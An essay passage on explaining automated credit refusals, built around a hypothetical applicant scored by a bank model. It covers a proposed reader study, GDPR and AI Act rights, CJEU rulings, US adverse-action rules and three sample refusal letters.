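Suppose the bank's letter tells Lucie that she needed 600 points and got 550. It says that she lost 100 points for arriving last year, 40 for each missed payment and 30 for every tenth of her income that she owes. It also says that SmartCredit does not count savings. Before the bank sends out thousands of letters like this one, it wants to know whether people can use them.

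It could recruit 300 people who have applied for loans but have no training in machine learning, including plenty of recent arrivals. Everyone would see Lucie's application, her score and the threshold. The bank would then divide them at random into three groups of 100:

- The first group would read the letter.
- The second would spend the same time studying the application without an explanation. Hase and Bansal tested the same people twice, so some of their gains could have come from a second look at the material.
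- The third would read an equally long and plausible letter by someone who had seen the application but knew nothing about SmartCredit.

Each person would then see 24 altered versions of Lucie's application and say whether SmartCredit would accept them. The bank would get the right answers by running SmartCredit, because the figures in the letter might be wrong. None of the versions should appear in the letter, half should be acceptances, and common sense should give the wrong answer for half. For example, if Lucie had twice the savings and one fewer missed payment, many people would expect her to be accepted, but she would score only 590 and be rejected. If she owed 70% of her income instead of 60% but had arrived ten years ago, she would score 620 and be accepted. Eight of the versions should depend on the arrival date, and the bank should report those results separately, since people could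 still do well on the rest if the letter left out the penalty on newcomers.

The bank should decide in advance what counts as success. Baer and colleagues treated 10 percentage points as the smallest difference that mattered, which seems reasonable here too. The letter group should beat each of the other groups by more than that, even after allowing for chance. If individual results vary as much as they did among Baer and colleagues' participants with perfect explanations, the margin of error is

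$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.237^2}{100}+\frac{0.237^2}{100}} \approx 0.066$$

or 6.6 points, so the letter group would need to lead by about 17. The average could still hide many people who had understood nothing, so at least 70 of the 100 should also get 18 or more answers right. Someone who guessed would do that only about once in 90 attempts.

A second part would test whether people can object to a decision. Each person would get another applicant's refusal and payslips, with the kind of explanation their group had received before (or none). In half the files, the bank would have made a mistake, such as entering a monthly income as a yearly one. People would say whether they would object and why, and a loan officer who didn't know their group would judge whether each objection justified reopening the case. The letter should produce more good objections without producing more objections to sound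 refusals.

If the letter group beat the group with no explanation but not the group with the invented letter, the bank would have to rewrite its letter. Any plausible account of lending would apparently have worked as well as the real letter, and the participants would have learned little about SmartCredit.

Even if the letter passes, up to 30 readers in 100 could fail the first part, and Lucie might be one of them. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes that people affected by a decision should be able to rerun it with different inputs and use the results in an appeal. Lucie could then change the arrival date herself and see her score rise from 550 to 650.

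## Judging whether an explanation meets a legal duty

A letter that passed this test could still be unlawful, because laws on data protection and credit set their own requirements. These laws differ, so a letter that satisfied an American court might not satisfy a European one. Several philosophers dispute the premise behind all of these laws, that the bank owes Lucie some account of its decision.

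### Why the bank might owe Lucie an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) uses a theory on which people have a right when one of their interests is important enough to justify placing duties on others. For the right to explanation, that interest is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. Roughly, Lucie needs to know how the bank makes its decisions in order to speak up for herself. Vredenburgh argues that opacity seriously threatens this interest, that people need certain explanations to protect it, and that the burden of giving them is tolerable. These explanations concern an institution's rules, and are both causal and normative. The bank would therefore have to tell Lucie that she lost 100 points for arriving last year, and why it thinks newcomers deserve to lose them.

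Vredenburgh writes about hierarchical institutions that people don't join by choice. Tax offices are a clear example, but a bank could reply that Lucie chose to apply and is free to try another. This reply is weak if the other banks buy their scores from the same company, since she would get the same result everywhere.

*Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) objects that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. *No right to an explanation* distinguishes several things the right might mean, including a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, and argues that in most cases people have no such right.

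Remedies may also matter more to Lucie than explanations. Suppose the bank offered everyone it refused a new decision within two weeks, by an officer who hadn't seen the score. Many people would prefer this to a letter explaining the refusal. To use an explanation, Lucie has to understand it, find evidence and persuade somebody, and people who are busy or don't speak the language well may not be able to. If a regulator checked how SmartCredit treats newcomers and made the bank drop an unjustified penalty, all newcomers would benefit, including those who never complain.

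But remedies often work better with an explanation. If Lucie wrongly thinks her income was the problem, she will bring her payslips to the officer and leave the records from her old bank at home. Checks on outcomes can't replace an explanation either, since the bank's decisions can be good overall even if it treated her improperly. The objections do count against a right to every kind of explanation. A history of SmartCredit's design would cost the bank a lot and do little for her. The right is easiest to defend if it covers whatever she needs to know to challenge the refusal, and European judges have interpreted it in much the same way.

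### When a score counts as a decision

In the EU, Lucie's rights come mainly from two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The bank may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with Lucie, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she has the right to get a person involved, to give her point of view and to contest the refusal. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

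Lenders often buy scores from other companies, which can make it unclear who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted that only the customers made decisions, she would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

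The CJEU held that the score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that whether the score is a decision therefore depends on a finding about how banks behave. The CJEU also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, so the bank has to comply with it even if Lucie never objects.

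If the bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below 600, Article 22 clearly applies. If an officer signs each refusal, the bank will probably say he made the decision. But if he signs 400 refusals a week and changes two of them, a court would probably still treat the score as the decision. If he changed 100, it might not, and Lucie could then lose her right to information under Article 15(1)(h).

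### What the CJEU requires

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, as Taylor mentions. The regulation refers to this right only in its introductory recitals, which aren't binding on their own. The CJEU settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made about them.

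A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to make sense of the assessment. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would get the same value. To check that information, she would also need a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

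The CJEU did not adopt this list. It started with the word "meaningful", which varies between language versions of the regulation. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish put more emphasis on importance. The English and German words can also suggest that information is easy to understand. The court decided that these meanings complement each other. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people give their point of view and contest the decision.

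The court concluded that an explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the system used and how. A company can't meet this standard just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also can't excuse itself by saying that the calculation is too complicated to explain.

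The CJEU told the court in Vienna that it could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment doesn't use the term. The CJEU didn't say that such an explanation is always enough. An explanation that left out an important consideration would hardly describe the principles actually applied.

If the bank claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much Lucie may see. The CJEU ruled that Austria could not exclude trade secrets from the right as a general rule. This procedure could also help in cases like CK's, where the explanation didn't match the decision. A regulator could rerun SmartCredit, which Lucie can't do herself, and compare the results with her letter.

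Her right to check the bank's data about her comes from a different part of Article 15. A good explanation of SmartCredit's logic might not reveal a clerk's mistake in that data, so she should also ask for a copy of it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has further rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Such a rule would have been relevant to the American health systems that treated predictions of cost as measures of need. Article 13 entitles the bank to information from SmartCredit's developer, but it doesn't entitle Lucie to anything.

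Under Article 86, as given on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't state the explanation's purpose. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge decisions effectively.

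Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc asks what the article adds if the GDPR includes a right to an explanation, but concludes that it can still be useful. It seems most useful when an officer really makes the decision but takes SmartCredit's score into account. Article 22 of the GDPR might not cover that case, but the decision would still be based on the system's output. The bank would have to explain how SmartCredit produced the score and how the officer used it.

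It is harder to say when Lucie can start using this right. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which mentions delays in preparing technical standards. Under the amended timetable in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the main requirements for systems like SmartCredit, including Article 13, apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But legislators also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so the bank could argue that no system is officially high-risk yet and nobody can use Article 86. Lucie could answer that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also mentions a grace period in the Act,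 which might protect a system the bank already uses. For now, Lucie would be safer relying on the GDPR.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks were common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons or tell the person that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, as in "you scored 550 and needed 600."

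The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered, even if the applicant wouldn't see how they relate to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant could work out what was wrong from that phrase, but "number of bank accounts" could mean too many or too few.

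The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing which factors to report from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors on which she did worst by comparison. Suppose SmartCredit takes points off as the bank's draft letter described, and the bank's records show these averages:

| Points lost for | Lucie | People who just passed | All applicants |
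|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 180 | 225 | 75 |
| Recent arrival | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 80 | 60 | 20 |

Compared with people who barely passed, Lucie did worst on recent arrival, by 80 points, and then on missed payments, by 20. She did better than them on debts, so debts wouldn't appear among her reasons. Compared with all applicants, she did worst on debts, by 105 points, then on recent arrival, by 90, and missed payments, by 60. The bank could probably send either list, but each would give her a different idea of what to do next.

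The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied the duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), stating that lenders may not use an algorithm so opaque that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a circular the following year, it warned them not to pick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

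The withdrawal didn't repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. A court can still conclude that a model's complexity is no excuse, though it can't cite the circulars as the regulator's current view. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents borrowers' interests, has published a paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents. If nobody could describe the pattern a model had found, an American bank would have trouble giving a specific reason based on it. Telling Lucie that the model had found "a pattern" would probably not satisfy a court.

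### What counts as meaningful to Lucie

The standard set by "meaningful" and "specific" varies with the reader. The philosopher Paul Grice's work in the 1970s helps explain why. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and saying only what is relevant. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is probably open. If the passer-by knew it was closed, he would have misled the driver without saying anything false.

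Refusal letters work the same way. If the bank writes, "Your debts are 60% of your income," Lucie will infer that her debts counted against her, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention them. If it lists only her debts and missed payments, she will infer that nothing else mattered much. If the bank knows that her arrival date lowered her score by 100 points, a letter that leaves this out is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

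Grice's two demands about quantity also fit the CJEU's judgment. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK too little information when it told her only that certain facts had equal weight. A complete description of the calculation would give her too much, because she couldn't find the parts she needed. The right amount depends on what she wants to do with the information, and the CJEU's emphasis on contesting the decision means the explanation should be written for that purpose.

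How much to explain also depends on who is reading. A list of SmartCredit's weights could be meaningful to an engineer and might help a developer meet its duties to the bank under Article 13, but it would mean almost nothing to Lucie. The bank therefore can't assume it has done its duty by sending her the developer's instructions. Neither European judgment requires companies to test their letters on readers, but a bank that had tested them would have much better evidence that they were intelligible than one that had only asked its lawyers to review them.

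"Logic involved" could mean the arithmetic inside the network or the considerations behind the decision. The CJEU quotes official guidelines telling companies to find simple ways to explain the rationale for a decision "or the criteria relied on in reaching" it. The "or" would let the bank tell Lucie that her arrival date was one of its criteria without explaining why it thinks newcomers are less likely to repay, which Vredenburgh would want it to explain.

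How specific a reason is depends on which possibilities it rules out. "Insufficient income" rules out missed payments as the problem. But if a clerk recorded Lucie's monthly income of €2,900 as her yearly income, she might read "insufficient income" and think the bank wanted someone richer. "Yearly income of €2,900" would let her see the mistake immediately.

Grice's account is limited here because it describes people who cooperate, while the bank and Lucie partly want different things. The bank may prefer a vague letter that gives her little to dispute. A legal duty to be informative is useful because she can't count on the bank to be as helpful as a friend.

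### When the letter and the model mean different things

Suppose the letter tells Lucie that SmartCredit rated her a "high credit risk", but SmartCredit's training labels were loan officers' past decisions. She will naturally think it predicts that she will miss payments, and will argue against that, when it actually predicts how a loan officer would have decided.

The bank can't defend the letter by saying that "high risk" has a technical meaning inside the model, because it addressed the letter to Lucie, who isn't part of any community that uses the words that way. In ordinary English, "high risk" means that she is unlikely to repay, and the bank has no good evidence for that if its model only imitates its officers. Retraining the model can cause the same problem by changing what a score means while the letter's wording stays the same.

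Such a model might not meet a condition in German law. Under the provision quoted in *OQ v Land Hessen*, scoring uses the probability of a person's "specific future behaviour", and the data must be demonstrably relevant to calculating that probability. Being refused by an officer isn't something Lucie does, so a prediction of it arguably isn't a score in this sense. The German court doubted whether the provision was compatible with EU law, so it may not help her much.

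If Cappelen and Dever are right that reasons require content, and SmartCredit's states have no content, then SmartCredit has no reasons. Asking for its reasons would be like asking why the king of France is bald when France has no king. The question assumes something false, so it has no correct answer. The bank could not comply with a law that required it to report SmartCredit's reasons.

The laws mostly assume less than this. Regulation B requires the lender to give its reasons, and the people who run the bank do have thoughts about Lucie. A counterfactual explanation such as "You would have passed if you had arrived ten years ago" can also be true even if nothing inside SmartCredit represents her arrival.

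The bank makes a stronger assumption when it writes that SmartCredit "considered" her a newcomer, or "recognised" that her income was unstable. These are claims about what the model represents, so they need the kind of evidence that Harding's tests provide. Article 13 of the AI Act also assumes that a system's output has a correct interpretation. The developer could supply one by recording what the training labels were and what the score predicts.

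### Three letters to Lucie

Suppose the bank refuses everyone below 600 automatically, and considers three short letters. The first gives a formula:

> Your score was 550. We calculated it as 300 + 650·σ(W₃·r(W₂·r(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃), where x is your application. The attached file contains the values of W and b.

This explanation is the most complete of the three and the least useful to Lucie. An expert with the file and definitions of the symbols could run SmartCredit on other applications and discover the penalty for newcomers. But the CJEU has ruled that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and the letter contains no specific reason for the refusal. A simple formula might be acceptable, though. If SmartCredit only subtracted points for debts, missed payments and recent arrival, the bank could write the calculation in one line that most people could follow.

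The second letter ranks the main factors:

> You scored 550 and needed 600. The main factors, in order of importance, were your level of debt, your length of residence and your missed payments.

An American court would probably accept this explanation, since it names factors that SmartCredit scored. A European court might not, because Lucie learns which of her data mattered but not how they led to the result. She might cut her debts to half her income, apply again and score only 580.

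The third letter is counterfactual:

> You scored 550 and needed 600. If your debts had been 40% of your income instead of 60%, you would have scored 610. With no missed payments, you would have scored 630. If you had arrived ten years ago, you would have scored 650. Your savings made no difference.

This comes closest to what the CJEU suggested, and Lucie can act on it by reducing her debts, proving that she made the payments or challenging the penalty for arriving recently. The letter probably also satisfies American law, because it mentions every principal factor. If it had included only the sentence about her debts, its advice would still have been correct, but she would not have known that the bank was penalising newcomers.

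Article 86 would matter if an officer made the final decision. The second and third letters would then need to explain how he used SmartCredit's score, which they could do in a sentence.

| | Formula | Ranked factors | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fails | Doubtful | Probably passes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Fails | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| US duty to give specific reasons | Fails | Probably passes | Probably passes |
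| What does the 550 mean? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What makes it mean that? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Which meaningful considerations led to it? | No answer | Partial answer | Better answer |

A letter can therefore be lawful without answering two of Lucie's three questions. The GDPR entitles her to know the "significance" of the processing, but the CJEU interprets this as the processing's importance for her, not the meaning of the score. She could argue that the principles SmartCredit applied include what its engineers trained it to predict. This seems reasonable, since she can't contest a score without knowing what it predicts, but neither judgment addresses this argument.

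A lawful explanation does not make the refusal lawful either. In the third letter, the bank admits that it takes 100 points off newcomers, and a court might find that this is discrimination. The letter would then have served its purpose by giving Lucie the evidence she needed.

The bank could answer her other two questions by adding, "SmartCredit learned from our repayment records for 2012 to 2020. Of the borrowers in those records whom it would have scored at about 550, 14% failed to repay." Lucie would then know what the score predicts and where the prediction comes from. She could also ask how many of those borrowers had recently arrived from abroad, where they had a long record of paying their debts.
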